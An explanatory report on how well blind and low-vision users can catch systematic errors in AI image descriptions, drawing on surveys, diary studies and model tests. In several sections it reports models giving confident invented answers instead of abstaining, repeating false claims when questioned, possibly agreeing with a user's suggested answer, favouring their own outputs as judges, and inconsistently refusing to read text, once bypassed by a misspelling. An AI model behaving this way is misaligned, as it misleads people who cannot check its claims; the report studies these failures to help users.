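# Whether Blind Users Can Detect Systematic Errors in AI Image Descriptions

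## What is an AI image description, and what makes an error in it systematic?

An AI image description is text or speech that a model produces about a photo, a video or a live camera view. Blind and low-vision (BLV) people use these descriptions to read labels and letters, identify objects and learn what is around them. BLV people include those who have no sight, those who perceive only light, and those whose sight is too limited for the task at hand. Some descriptions are wrong, and someone who cannot see the image has no direct way to tell which. Researchers have studied which errors BLV people notice, what evidence they use, and whether their trust matches the system's accuracy. The hardest errors to detect are systematic ones, which recur in the same form under the same conditions.

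AI visual description is now routine for blind and low-vision (BLV) people. In 2025 the American Foundation for the Blind surveyed 1,735 US adults, 1,070 of them disabled. Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) report in *Innovation for Access* that 79% of the BLV respondents used AI visual description. Of the 290 BLV users whose answers they analyzed, 51% used it at least once a day and 36% weekly, while only 9% of sighted users used it daily. The most common use was reading text (93% of BLV users), followed by describing photos and scenes (78% each) and finding out details of an object, "such as what is in a can" (76%).

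### One can, from photo to follow-up

Suppose a blind man wants a diet cola. He takes a can from a shelf that also holds ordinary cola, opens Be My AI, a feature of the Be My Eyes phone app, and photographs the can with the rear camera. The app gives no live guidance as he does this, so he may not know what he has photographed until the description arrives, as the British sight-loss charity Henshaws warns in *Be My AI*. The label may face away from the lens, or his thumb may cover half of it.

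The app sends the photo to a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Such a model typically has a vision component, which converts the picture into numbers, and a language component, which is trained on vast amounts of text and generates the answer a word or part of a word at a time. At each step it picks a likely continuation, given the image, the developer's instructions and the words so far. The answer therefore depends on both the photo and which things usually appear together in the training data.

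The developer's instructions also shape the description. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to use for two weeks in late 2024. The app sent each photo with an instruction to write one sentence that would be useful to a blind person and to leave out anything already obvious to them. An instruction like that means most of the picture will go unmentioned.

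Be My AI generates its reply word by word but delivers it all at once. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* explains that it does this to work better with screen readers, the software that reads the display aloud (VoiceOver on iPhones, TalkBack on Android). The man hears that he is holding a red can of cola and asks whether it is diet.

In the diary study's app, the model received each follow-up question together with the original photo and the whole conversation so far. So when the man asks a second question, the model answers from the same picture, and its input includes its own earlier words, "can of cola". If the word "diet" was outside the frame, a follow-up question cannot reveal it. The man can send a new picture with the can turned round, or call a sighted volunteer from the same screen. The system may also abstain and ask for another picture, which Be My Eyes states Be My AI will do when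 the first is out of focus or off center. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues found follow-up questions in 375 of 551 diary entries, or 68%.

### From short labels to long conversations

Be My Eyes began in 2015 as a way to reach sighted volunteers by phone camera, and added Be My AI in 2023. Microsoft launched Seeing AI in 2017 with separate channels for different tasks, including one for reading short text. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app is now available in the iOS App Store* called the channel for describing whole scenes "experimental". Microsoft's *Seeing AI* page now lists reading, describing photos and identifying products among the free app's uses, and the app also includes a conversational model.

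Envision, which makes an app and smart glasses for blind users, has also moved toward spoken requests. Its co-founder explained in Double Tap's *Envision Ally* that users no longer have to learn which button does what, because "you just talk to it". Envision's sample requests for wearers of its glasses include "Describe what I am holding". Meta's glasses answer a similar spoken request, have an optional setting for more detailed responses, and can call a Be My Eyes volunteer.

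Aira, a Californian company, has connected its users with trained human assistants for more than a decade. According to Semafor's *How AI is making assistance for the visually impaired more accessible* (2026), it now also offers AI, after working with Google DeepMind. Aira's chief executive told Semafor that some tasks, such as counting the stairs left in a staircase, are still too difficult for AI. Google DeepMind's *Project Astra* presents a prototype that the two companies refined together. The prototype describes the scene as the camera moves, and a human professional oversees it live for early testers.

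Conversation has made the answers much longer. *Say It My Way* (2026), a University of Maryland study, collected 55 interactions with Be My AI in a lab and 363 in daily life, all from 11 blind participants. Robinson (2026), writing for the university, reports that their questions were typically 10 to 20 words long and the answers more than ten times as long. Some conversations went on for 21 exchanges. One participant, checking bread dough, asked separately about its size, surface, the air bubbles and the flour.

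An old-style label made one claim, such as "cola", which was either true or false. A 150-word description may make a dozen claims about the can, the table and the light, one of them false, so a listener can no longer simply accept or reject the whole description.

### Random, systematic and shared errors

The distinction between random and systematic error comes from the science of measurement. The international metrology committee JCGM defines random error as the part of an error that varies unpredictably when someone repeats the measurement, and systematic error as the part that stays constant or varies predictably. For image descriptions, repeating the measurement means running the model on another photo of the same thing, or again on the same photo.

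Suppose the man's hand shakes, the label blurs, and the model outputs "cola" for a diet cola. He takes a second photo and hears "diet cola". The first error was random, and the second photo exposed it. If each photo has an independent 10% chance of producing a wrong answer, two photos will both produce wrong answers 1% of the time, and three photos will all do so 0.1% of the time. Even when all the answers are wrong, they may well differ, which would warn him of an error.

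A model might instead output "cola" for every can of this diet cola. Ten photos would then produce the same wrong word ten times, which sounds like confirmation to the listener. The arithmetic for repeated photos does not apply here because the errors are not independent. According to the JCGM notes, a person can correct for a systematic error once it is known, even if its cause is not. A user who knew of this error would interpret "cola" as "cola or diet cola" and ask someone which it was.

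Real models do behave like this under some conditions. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of familiar things, for instance by adding a fourth stripe to the three-striped Adidas logo or a third leg to a bird. They asked five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to count. All five scored 100% on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones they gave the familiar, wrong answer 75.7% of the time, and changing the image resolution made little difference. Newer models have since replaced all five, and a four-striped Adidas shoe is much rarer than a diet cola, so this rate does not predict how often models would make such errors in a kitchen. But the pattern does carry over. Testing a model only on common objects can miss its errors on less common ones, just as testing these five only on ordinary logos would have.

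*Vision Language Models are Biased* shows errors tied to a particular kind of picture. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) measured how often errors recur on the same item, using models that read the elements of a computer screen. With a small Qwen3-VL model, 93.2% of the errors on new screens fell on elements that the model had misread before, although those elements made up only 36% of what it read. Errors also recurred far more often than chance would predict when the researchers let the model vary its wording at random. For InternVL3, which is from another model family, the excess over chance was much smaller and missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. Photos probably add more random error than screenshots do, because a screenshot is flat and sharp, while a can held in the hand turns and catches the light.

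*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026) conjectures that a model may keep making the same mistake because of how its vision and language components are connected. On this account, the vision component may distinguish a thing and the language component may have the word for it, yet the combined model fails to recognize it if it never appeared in the paired images and text of later training. A model could miss diet cola for this reason. The conjecture would explain several known failures, including the tendency to rely on general knowledge over the image.

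A systematic error is shared when several models make it in the same way. For example, the man sends his photo to three apps, all three wrongly return "cola", and he opens the can. The evidence that models share errors is fairly strong, though most of it measures something slightly different from what he needs to know. In *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues (2026) tested small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on questions about everyday photos, and counted an error only when a model failed on all three tries. For any two models, both failed about a third of the questions that at least one of them failed (an overlap of 0.32 to 0.37). In 71–76% of those joint failures, another model acting as judge assigned both models the same type of failure, such as miscounting or misreading text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested 24 models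 on visual reasoning. On tasks that at least five models failed, a median of 80% of the failing models failed for the same reason.

A user is deceived when two models give the same wrong answer. If they misread a label differently, the user hears them disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same error on written multiple-choice questions without pictures. Across 71 models, two models that both erred chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, where random choice would give one third. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, which gives reason to doubt that better models will make a second opinion more independent.

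Two further terms describe the content of an error. A hallucination is a statement that nothing in the image supports, such as a mention of a straw in a can that has none. An omission leaves out something important. For example, "a can of soda" is an accurate description of the diet cola, but it doesn't help a man choose between two sodas. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues distinguished between the two when they graded answers to follow-up questions. They counted an answer that missed something but contained nothing false as "partially correct", and one that mixed true and false statements as "partially incorrect". Both kinds of error can be random or systematic. A model may leave out the word "diet" once because of glare, or every time because the word is small.

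### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Detecting errors can involve three abilities: noticing that one description is wrong, knowing how often the system is wrong, and noticing that its errors follow a pattern. A blind user can have any one of these without the others.

To notice a single error, a user needs evidence about the particular item described. If an AI tool describes a can of diet cola as "cola", a sighted user can look at the can and read "diet". A blind user has the description instead of that look, so the evidence has to come from another photo, another model, another sense, another person, or general knowledge. Sometimes these sources are enough. One respondent to the American Foundation for the Blind's survey asked an AI tool for the directions on a tube of topical medication and was told to chew four tablets twice a day. The answer was clearly wrong because the respondent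 was holding a tube.

Touch may not reveal that a description has confused diet cola with regular cola, since both cans have the same shape and size. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) suggests that this kind of similarity may explain why blind and low-vision (BLV) participants in an earlier experiment with sodas and canned foods missed recognition errors. The same paper notes that most description tools offer few aids for spotting errors, such as confidence ratings or lists of other likely descriptions. A user with low vision may be able to see the can's color but not read the small print.

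A user can know how often the system is wrong on average and still be misled. Suppose the man photographs 100 cans in a month: 30 of ordinary cola, 10 of diet cola and 60 of other things. The app is right about everything except the diet cola, which it always calls "cola". If he believes the app is right 90% of the time, his overall estimate is correct. Yet the app is wrong in 10 of the 40 cases when he hears "cola", and every time he is holding a diet cola. When he hears "tomatoes", he has no reason to doubt it. Calibrated trust, which is high where the system is usually right and low where it is usually wrong, would require him to know which kinds of cans the app gets wrong.

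To find this pattern by himself, he would have to catch several of the errors and remember what they had in common. A sighted user builds up such a record without trying. The blind user's record is skewed because he counts every error he misses as a success. Ten diet colas that he never questioned count as ten correct answers, so he comes to trust the descriptions more where he should trust them less. A friend who looks into the refrigerator can correct him about one can or all ten. But the misread cans may share a typeface, a color scheme or the glare of a kitchen lamp, and he would need someone to describe that to him too.

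## Which errors do current systems make, and which of them recur?

The fullest record of errors in AI image descriptions from daily life is the GPT-4o diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues. Thirteen of its 20 participants were blind and seven had low vision, and all had used AI description apps before. Each of the 551 diary entries included the photo, the description and any conversation that followed, so the researchers could compare the app's descriptions and answers with the photos.

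They gave each first description 3 points if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one, and 1 if it had two or more. Of these descriptions, 505 (91.8%) had none, 41 had one and only 4 had more. In one of the flawed descriptions, the model called a charger for watch batteries a dial for adjusting volume or light. The same team's earlier diary study used a Microsoft captioning model from before the current generation, and only 32% of its 316 descriptions matched what a person would have written. The two studies used different scales, but the improvement is large.

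The 91.8% figure is still generous, because the app asked for only one sentence, which leaves little room for error. The scale also does not penalize omissions, so "a can of soda" would receive the top score for a diet cola.

The app did much worse on follow-up questions. Participants asked 626, and the researchers judged that the photo held enough evidence to answer 549 of them. They rated 311 of the responses to those 549 questions correct, 35 partially correct, 43 partially incorrect because they mixed true and false statements, and 79 incorrect. In the remaining cases, the app abstained, ignored the question, or gave no response because of a technical failure. In total, 122 of the 549 responses (22.2%) contained something false.

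The 22.2% figure is a share of all answerable questions, including the 81 that the app didn't answer. When the app refuses to answer, the user at least knows that something is missing. Of the 468 answers the app gave, 26% contained something false, and this figure is more useful to someone who has just heard an answer.

Reading text was the most common request and the least reliable. Of 156 such questions, 54 (34.6%) got a wholly or partly false answer and 28 got a refusal. Among the 118 that got a real answer, 46% of the answers were at least partly wrong. The mistakes were often in numbers, such as cooking times, oven temperatures, portion sizes and medicine doses. A dose of 100 mg misread as 200 mg would sound plausible, whereas the error was easier to notice when a person with a tube of ointment was told to chew four tablets. Questions about visible features such as color had the highest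 rate of fully correct answers (77.1%), followed by requests to verify something (68.3%) and to identify something (57.9%). Nearly a third of the 21 or so questions about where an object was got an answer that was at least partly false.

When the app declined to read text, it was usually because the model treated the content as sensitive, not because the photo was hard to read. When the text was unreadable, the app tended to give a confident answer anyway. The refusals were also inconsistent. One participant could not get a person's gender or eye color, while two others heard descriptions of their own appearance, and one of those two also got a full transcription of a letter about his salary. Another participant got past the restriction by accidentally misspelling the request.

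These figures come from 20 experienced users who contributed between 5 and 62 entries each, so a few people heavily influence the totals. The researchers had also told them not to base critical decisions on the app. A diary of everyday photos cannot show which errors recur, because participants did not systematically photograph the same objects again. Identifying recurring errors requires knowing what triggers them.

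### Blurred, badly framed and rotated photos

The most obvious possible cause of errors is the photo. *It's trained by non-disabled people* examined this with a survey of users and a test of models.

The March 2025 survey asked 86 blind and low-vision screen-reader users in the US how often they encountered different errors when identifying products, on a scale from 1 (never) to 6 (very frequently). Missing information was the most frequent, averaging 3.82, followed by partially correct descriptions at 3.32, inaccurate ones at 3.24, and completely invented ones at 2.66. People complained of hearing "beans" without the kind of bean, or everything printed on a lipstick except the name of its color. They had also heard garlic powder described as turmeric, frozen shrimp as frozen chicken and, in one case, green beans as spark plugs.

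This ranking probably reflects which errors people notice as much as which are common. Someone who hears only "beans" knows that the kind is missing, but someone who hears "canned peaches" about a can of pears has a complete answer and no reason to ask again. One respondent did get that answer, and her husband is very allergic to peaches. Respondents could report only the errors they had found out about, so the survey very likely understates how common plausible wrong answers are.

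The test avoids this problem because the researchers could see the products. They took 1,859 photos from VizWiz, a collection of pictures that blind people took to get help with something. Of these, 729 had no defects and 1,130 had at least one. The researchers kept only photos that most sighted crowdworkers had been able to describe and whose product they could identify themselves. So a person could still identify the product in every photo the models failed on.

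Four models then described each photo. The researchers checked all 7,436 captions by hand and counted a caption as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety and contained no major falsehood. This standard is much stricter than the diary study's scoring of first descriptions because it also counts omissions as failures. The table shows the share of photos each model got right.

| Defect in the photo | Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
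|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
| Bad framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
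| All three | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |
| Any defect | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 failed on 1.5% of the clean photos and 25% of the defective ones. Nearly 60% of the defective photos had more than one defect. Models also differ in which defects they handle poorly. When the package was sideways, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell fairly little, while Molmo's fell by more than half.

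A rounded label by itself made no significant difference to whether the four newer models identified the product, although several survey respondents blamed round bottles and cans for errors. Their view fits an earlier test, cited by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, in which Seeing AI and the OrCam reader got every word on flat printed material such as magazines but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. The respondents may still be right about small print, because identifying a product is easier than reading all the directions on an eye-drop bottle. A large panel of text, however, reduced the newer models' odds of a correct caption by 43.5%. Molmo, for instance, called a carton of O Organics almond milk "Horizon Organic", apparently because it had picked up the word "organics".

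Whether these errors recur depends on what went wrong. In one of the paper's examples, all four models failed to identify a box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, in a photo that was blurred, turned 90 degrees, and cut off half of the "M". In a second photo, the camera had moved slightly and the whole "M" was visible. Three of the four models got it right, even though the box was still blurred and sideways. With those three models, taking another photo would have worked, and the user would have heard the answer change.

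A blurred image of a can of light red kidney beans produced a different kind of failure. GPT-4.1 identified it correctly, but Gemini called it sliced strawberries in syrup, Llama called it tomato soup and Molmo called it turkey chili. A user who consulted all four would have been confused, but would also have had clear warning that at least some of the answers were wrong.

In a photo of a 12-pack of Sprite Zero, "Zero" was visible but "Sprite" was not. GPT-4.1 called it Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models called it Pepsi. Another photo, of a can of Manwich, a sauce for sloppy joes, showed part of the logo and a lot of tomato. All four models identified it as plain tomato sauce.

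A likely explanation is that blur leads to varied guesses, whereas a missing name leads models to similar ones, though four packages are too few to establish this. If the photo shows a blue soda box with "Zero" on it but not the name, every model guesses from the same familiar sodas. Asking another model, or asking again about the same photo, does not correct this kind of error. Turning the box around would probably fix it, but the user first has to suspect that something is out of frame.

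When a tool told users that a photo was not good enough, only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why. Users who don't know what is wrong with a photo may repeat the mistake and cause systematic errors, though the paper did not test this. For example, if a man always holds cans with his thumb over the same part of the label, the same errors will recur even if the model has no particular trouble with that product. A sighted friend photographing the same can would never see those errors.

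### Braille, assistive devices and other languages

A model can handle the content of a photo badly even when the photo is perfectly sharp. In *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users*, Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues (2025) looked for such content. They first surveyed 106 people with visual impairments about what they used AI for and where it fell short. They then built five groups of tasks from the replies and tested 12 freely available models, though not every model on every task.

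The clearest result is that models misidentify assistive devices more often than ordinary objects. One study tested seven models on 1,036 short videos that blind and low-vision people had filmed of household objects. The models named ordinary objects correctly 52% to 70% of the time, but assistive devices, such as braille displays, only 21% to 44% of the time. Each model's accuracy was 21 to 35 percentage points lower on assistive devices. One model identified a liquid level indicator, which helps a blind person fill a cup without spilling, as a "measuring cup".

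Karamolegkou and colleagues suggest that such objects are rarer in the training data. If so, taking another video or switching to a model with similar training should help little. The researchers did not report how often the models gave the *same* wrong name, so we can only guess how many of these errors are shared in that sense. "Measuring cup" does seem like an answer that several models might give.

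Asking questions in languages other than English also triggered errors. The researchers translated 500 VizWiz questions into 34 languages. PaliGemma, the best model in English, fell from 75.6% to 16.9%. Qwen2-VL, the best in the other languages, scored 44.9%, compared with 61.9% in English. Some of this drop is unrelated to vision, because the models often replied in English to questions in other languages. But one example is hard to explain that way. A model correctly answered "dog years" when asked in English for the title of a book, but when asked in Greek about a Greek version of the same cover, it replied in Greek that the question could not be answered.

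Errors on culture-specific pictures were mostly omissions. The team read 100 captions from each of the two models that did best on these pictures, and about a third were accurate but generic. For example, one caption described a South Korean 500-won coin only as an elegant coin with a bird in flight, which would not help someone counting change.

Most of the models could not read braille. The researchers had eight models transcribe computer-generated images of braille sentences, and scored how closely the transcriptions matched the original sentences on a scale from 0 to 100. Seven models scored below 10, while Qwen2-VL scored 73.8.

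Those results came from artificial images and models from 2024 and early 2025. *Learning to Read Braille* (Jangra, Gawane and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models on 259 real photographs of braille from the internet and books. On braille that spells words out letter by letter, GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed 54% of the images without a mistake, compared with 11% for the slightly older GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 3% for each of five other models. On contracted braille, the form used in most books and signs, where one cell can stand for a whole word, GPT-6.1 Sol transcribed only 11% correctly, though there were only 44 such images. An agent running on Claude Opus 5.5, which could crop and enlarge the picture with software tools, transcribed 88% of the letter-by-letter images and 41% of the contracted ones correctly, taking about three minutes per image.

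This error is disappearing in some systems but remains fully present in others. The models that failed often produced fluent text unrelated to the dots, when reporting the failure would have been far more useful.

Jangra and colleagues also found that high accuracy on artificial images may not carry over to real photographs. They trained one model on computer-generated braille from the earlier Copenhagen work, and it got 96% of new images of the same kind exactly right, but only 3.3% of the real photographs of letter-by-letter braille. This is a more extreme version of the product-photo result, and a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure for blind users that comes from clean pictures.

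### Questions the image cannot answer

Some questions can't be answered from the picture, because the label faces the wall or the keys are in another room. A model should then abstain, but the seven models in the Copenhagen benchmark properly handled only 8% to 18% of the questions about things that did not appear in the videos. One model answered "Amazon" when asked what was written on a parcel, although the video did not show it. Instructions to express uncertainty improved some models a little, but led others to express doubt about questions that they could have answered.

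Anders Søgaard, one of the researchers, told Sybille Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers" (*When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it*, Hildebrandt, 2026). This is his impression of the outputs, since the benchmark's scores measure whether answers were right, not how sure they sounded, but it fits what the diary study found with unreadable text.

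When models invent answers, the problem seems to be less that they can't detect missing information than that they answer anyway. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) asked eleven models questions about ordinary photos. Half the questions could not be answered from the photo. When asked these questions directly, the eight open models abstained on 11.4% of the unanswerable ones and the three proprietary models on 16.3%. When asked instead whether the photo contained enough information to answer, yes or no, they flagged 78.0% and 94.9% of the unanswerable questions, respectively. In a small model whose internal activity the researchers examined, that activity distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions quite well even when the model invented an answer. He and Chen suspect that training rewards models for answering regardless of the evidence.

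This suggests asking "does the photo show enough to tell?" before asking the question itself. Users would get far more warnings, but many would be false alarms, because the proprietary models also rejected about 32% of the answerable questions in the yes-or-no version. Blind people did not take the photos, so the numbers could be quite different for a blurred photo of a can.

A new photo often helps with a question of this kind. In *Say It My Way*, about 5.5% of cases remained unanswerable, while participants resolved another 10.4% by sending Be My AI more pictures. One participant photographed a yogurt several times until the app found the expiration date. But people send another picture when they realize the first one failed, and nothing about "Amazon" indicates a failure.

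### How good are the models of late 2026?

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are now old models, so their error rates are not a sound guide to systems at the end of 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) gives the best recent evidence on simple mistakes. It has 544 prompts, some with images, that most people find easy, grouped in families of four close variants. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

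The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. They averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%, when they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these errors than with text.

These results do not show how often models make errors in daily life. The test is harder than an average day in one respect, because the researchers built it from prompts that at least one model had already failed. It is easier in another, because the researchers' own prompts do not reproduce the thumbs and motion blur of VizWiz photos. The spread between models may matter more to blind users than the top scores. The weakest of the 12 models that Kelly and colleagues plotted met the strict standard on only 18.6% of the families. An app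 that has to answer quickly and cheaply may well run on one of the smaller models, and its users may not know which.

The gap between the two standards is somewhat encouraging about recurrence, because a retry may expose an error if the model is right on one try and wrong on the next. Given several attempts, the five best models answered correctly at least once in every family. A model could still fail every time on a particular variant.

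We can only extrapolate how these models would do on the 1,130 defective product photos, because that test used models from 2024 and 2025. They would very probably beat GPT-4.1's 75%, given how much braille reading improved between two OpenAI models of the same year. Better vision can reduce errors caused by blur and rotation, but it can't recover a word outside the frame. A better model can make a better guess at that word from the rest of the package, or abstain.

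### Which errors survive a second attempt

Asking the model again about the same photo tests only whether its answer is stable. Taking a new photo also changes the evidence, and is nearly always better. How much asking another model helps depends on how independent it is of the first.

Checking one app's description against another's is often a less independent test than it seems. *It's trained by non-disabled people* reports that Seeing AI, Be My AI and ChatGPT all ran on OpenAI models of the GPT-4 class at the time of the survey, so someone who compared two of them might have been asking nearly the same model twice. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer and with the same architecture agree more on their wrong answers, though they tested this on written questions.

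Models from different developers can also make the same errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) looked for cases in which three independently trained models were all wrong, highly confident, and giving answers that hardly depended on the picture. It found only 11 across three sets of test questions, and in the six it presents, the models gave the same wrong answer. These cases show that confident shared errors exist, but provide little evidence of how common they are. One of the three sets, POPE, consists of yes-or-no questions, so any two models that get a question wrong must give the same answer.

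A participant in the diary study asked an app whether there was blue mold on his cheese. The app said there was none, but a friend could see it. If he had asked a second model and it had also been wrong, he would have gotten the same answer twice. Two wrong answers to an open question, such as "What does the surface of the cheese look like?", could at least differ.

Another option is to have a second model check the first answer, but so far this has not worked well. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted the failures in answers for blind and low-vision users into 12 types, planted them in good answers about video clips, and asked seven models to name the type. GPT-5.4 did best, naming the planted type 52.6% of the time with two guesses allowed. Naming the type of error is harder than noticing that there is one, so a user might get a useful warning more often than that. But GPT-5.4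 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two strongest checkers, were weak on omitted evidence, contradictions within an answer, and answers that should have been a request for clarification. Omissions were also what the 86 survey respondents complained about most. Having a model judge its own answers looks even less reliable, since GPT-5.4 preferred its own answer to the reference answer in 94.2% of comparisons.

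The table below sorts the errors by what triggers them. "Shown" means a test or a reported example directly supports the entry, and "inferred" means the entry goes beyond what anyone measured. The row on altered objects draws on Vo and colleagues' experiment with images of objects that had extra stripes or legs.

| Trigger | Typical error | Would a retry repeat it? | Would another model repeat it? |
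|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, or a label slightly out of position | Wrong product, or right brand and wrong variety | Often not, if the new photo is a little better (shown for one medicine box) | It may fail too, but with a different answer (shown for one can of beans) |
| Product name outside the frame | A familiar brand that fits the rest of the package | Yes with the same photo; probably not once the package is turned (inferred) | Often (shown for one soda box, where three of four models agreed) |
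| Sideways package | Missing or wrong details | Probably not, once it is upright (inferred) | Depends on the model: 35% to 89% correct (shown) |
| The user's own habit, such as a thumb on the label | The same misreading each time | Yes, until the habit changes (inferred) | Likely, if the thumb hides the key word (inferred) |
| Doses, times and other numbers in print | A plausible wrong number | Unclear; a close-up may help (inferred) | Unclear; nobody compared models on this |
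| Assistive devices and other rare objects | The name of a common look-alike | Likely (inferred) | Likely to fail (shown for seven models), perhaps with the same name (inferred) |
| Braille | Fluent, unrelated text | Likely with most models (inferred) | Most fail (shown), probably with different text (inferred) |
| Familiar object with an unusual detail | The usual version of the object | Likely; changing the resolution made little difference (shown) | Yes (shown for five models) |
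| Question in a language other than English | Wrong answer, needless refusal or a reply in English | Likely in that language; English may work better (inferred) | Likely to do worse than in English (shown for nine models) |
| Answer not in the picture | A confident guess | Likely with the same photo (inferred); a new photo often solves it (shown) | Likely to guess too (shown); two wrong yes-or-no answers always match |
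| Counting and fine visual detail | Wrong number, color or position | Sometimes; the best models are right on most tries (shown) | Sometimes (inferred) |
| Request about a person or a private document | Refusal | Not always; a change of wording can lift it (shown) | Unclear; developers set different limits (inferred) |

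## How do blind people check a description in daily life?

Blind people have roughly five ways to check an AI description. They can compare it with what they already know, ask the app a follow-up question, take another photo, try another app or device, or ask a sighted person. Each usually takes more effort than the one before it.

Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) describe these checks in detail in *Misfitting With AI*. They interviewed 26 US adults in September and October 2023, 25 of them totally blind (12 of whom could perceive light) and one with low vision. All 26 used Seeing AI, but only seven used Be My AI, which was new at the time, so most of the errors participants described came from older tools that read text or name objects. Newer models probably make fewer of these errors, but the later studies below found people checking in much the same ways.

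Many of the errors involved the layout of documents. Seeing AI read "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1, when the deadline was January 10. It interrupted a brownie recipe with nutrition facts from the same box. It also read out the questions on forms without mentioning the blanks for the answers. Other errors involved language and culture. One participant could not get Korean text read at all. Seeing AI also described an Apsara, a dancer in Cambodian tradition, on a T-shirt as an animal, but the owner knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it.

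### Comparing it with what they already know

The T-shirt's owner caught the error from memory alone. This check needs no device or other person, and it catches errors that sound implausible to the listener. Another participant used Be My AI in a familiar bar and heard it name brands that the bar did not sell. Participants corrected many small misreadings almost without noticing, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" and "Heetos" for Cheetos. In *Say It My Way*, the University of Maryland's study of Be My AI, a woman asked for the expiration date on a bag of salad and got "February 2024", which she knew was too old.

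Plausible errors go unnoticed because the user has no reason to doubt them. The date on a salad could be wrong by a week, and October 1 is as believable a deadline as January 10. Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026), in *More Than Just Access*, interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people and found that checking was easiest when they already knew something about the subject. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because of such knowledge. But people often turn to an app because they don't know the subject, so this check tends to fail when they need it most.

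Past experience can also lead a user to doubt a correct description. A school employee photographed the staff room, and Be My AI described a vending machine. The employee had worked in several schools without coming across one in a staff lounge, and doubted the description until a colleague confirmed that the machine was there.

People seem to rely on plausibility most when reading text, where a wrong number can sound as likely as the right one. Participants in *Say It My Way* checked text less often than locations or descriptions, and generally accepted it if it matched what they expected. A few accepted wrong readings of microwave panels and washing machine knobs.

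### Asking a follow-up question

A follow-up question takes a few seconds to ask, plus the time to hear the answer. It can bring out omitted details or reveal that a statement was a guess. Adnin and Das (2024) interviewed and observed 19 blind people who regularly used Be My AI, and had them explore a sample photo with it. The app described a man walking with a white cane and a guide dog, apparently a Rottweiler. Three participants doubted the breed, one because she knew that Rottweilers rarely work as guide dogs. Another asked the app if it was sure about the Rottweiler, and it confidently repeated the answer. He then asked it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, and it replied that it had assumed so because of the white cane.

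The participants had noticed that two claims did not fit together, and it turned out that little evidence supported "guide dog". At least in this case, asking for evidence was more useful than asking for reassurance.

Even so, a follow-up question is usually a weak check, because the same model answers it using the same photo and its own earlier answer. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed someone who had sent Be My AI a photo from a nature trail. It described their white cane as a hiking pole, and when they asked whether the object was a hiking pole or a white cane, it again answered that it was a hiking pole.

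A model may also accept a user's correction too easily. A man in *Say It My Way* heard that a dog bed in a supermarket cost $699.90. He asked whether the price was $69.99, and the app then gave him the correct price. The researchers could not tell whether the model had reread the price tag or merely agreed with him. His question already contained the answer, so "What digits are on the tag?" would have been a better test. Both users already had a good idea of the truth. Someone without that knowledge could not have judged whether a repeated answer was true or whether a changed one was a real correction.

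Some follow-up questions do work, and Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a good example in *ADCanvas*. They built a tool on Google's Gemini 2.5 models that helps blind and low-vision people write audio description, the narration that tells an audience what a video shows. Twelve video creators tried it on short clips. One of them, reviewing an AI-written script for a clip about a cake baked in a mug, noticed that the cake was suddenly finished and asked how it had been baked. The answer was that it had been microwaved for 50 to 60 seconds, which gave the impression that the video showed a microwave.

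He then asked whether a microwave was visible at that point in the video. The model answered that it was not, and that the cooking instructions appeared as on-screen text a few seconds later. He had the script changed to include the text. So the model, working from the same video, corrected a false impression that its earlier answer had created.

This worked because the model's answer about the baking was accurate and was missing only the source of the information, which the new question was about. If the model had misread "50-60 seconds", a question about the microwave would not have exposed the mistake.

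Another creator in the same study found that the script called the chocolate chips "optional", and asked the model where they were described that way. The model cited a line of the script, which was also AI-written. He learned of a caption reading "CHOCOLATE CHIPS OPTIONAL" only when he asked whether the video displayed any text. A third creator twice told the model to describe a scene in as much detail as possible. Both answers mentioned the man's dark curly hair, white T-shirt and "sorrowful grimace". A listener may take the second answer as independent confirmation of the first, but both came from the same model.

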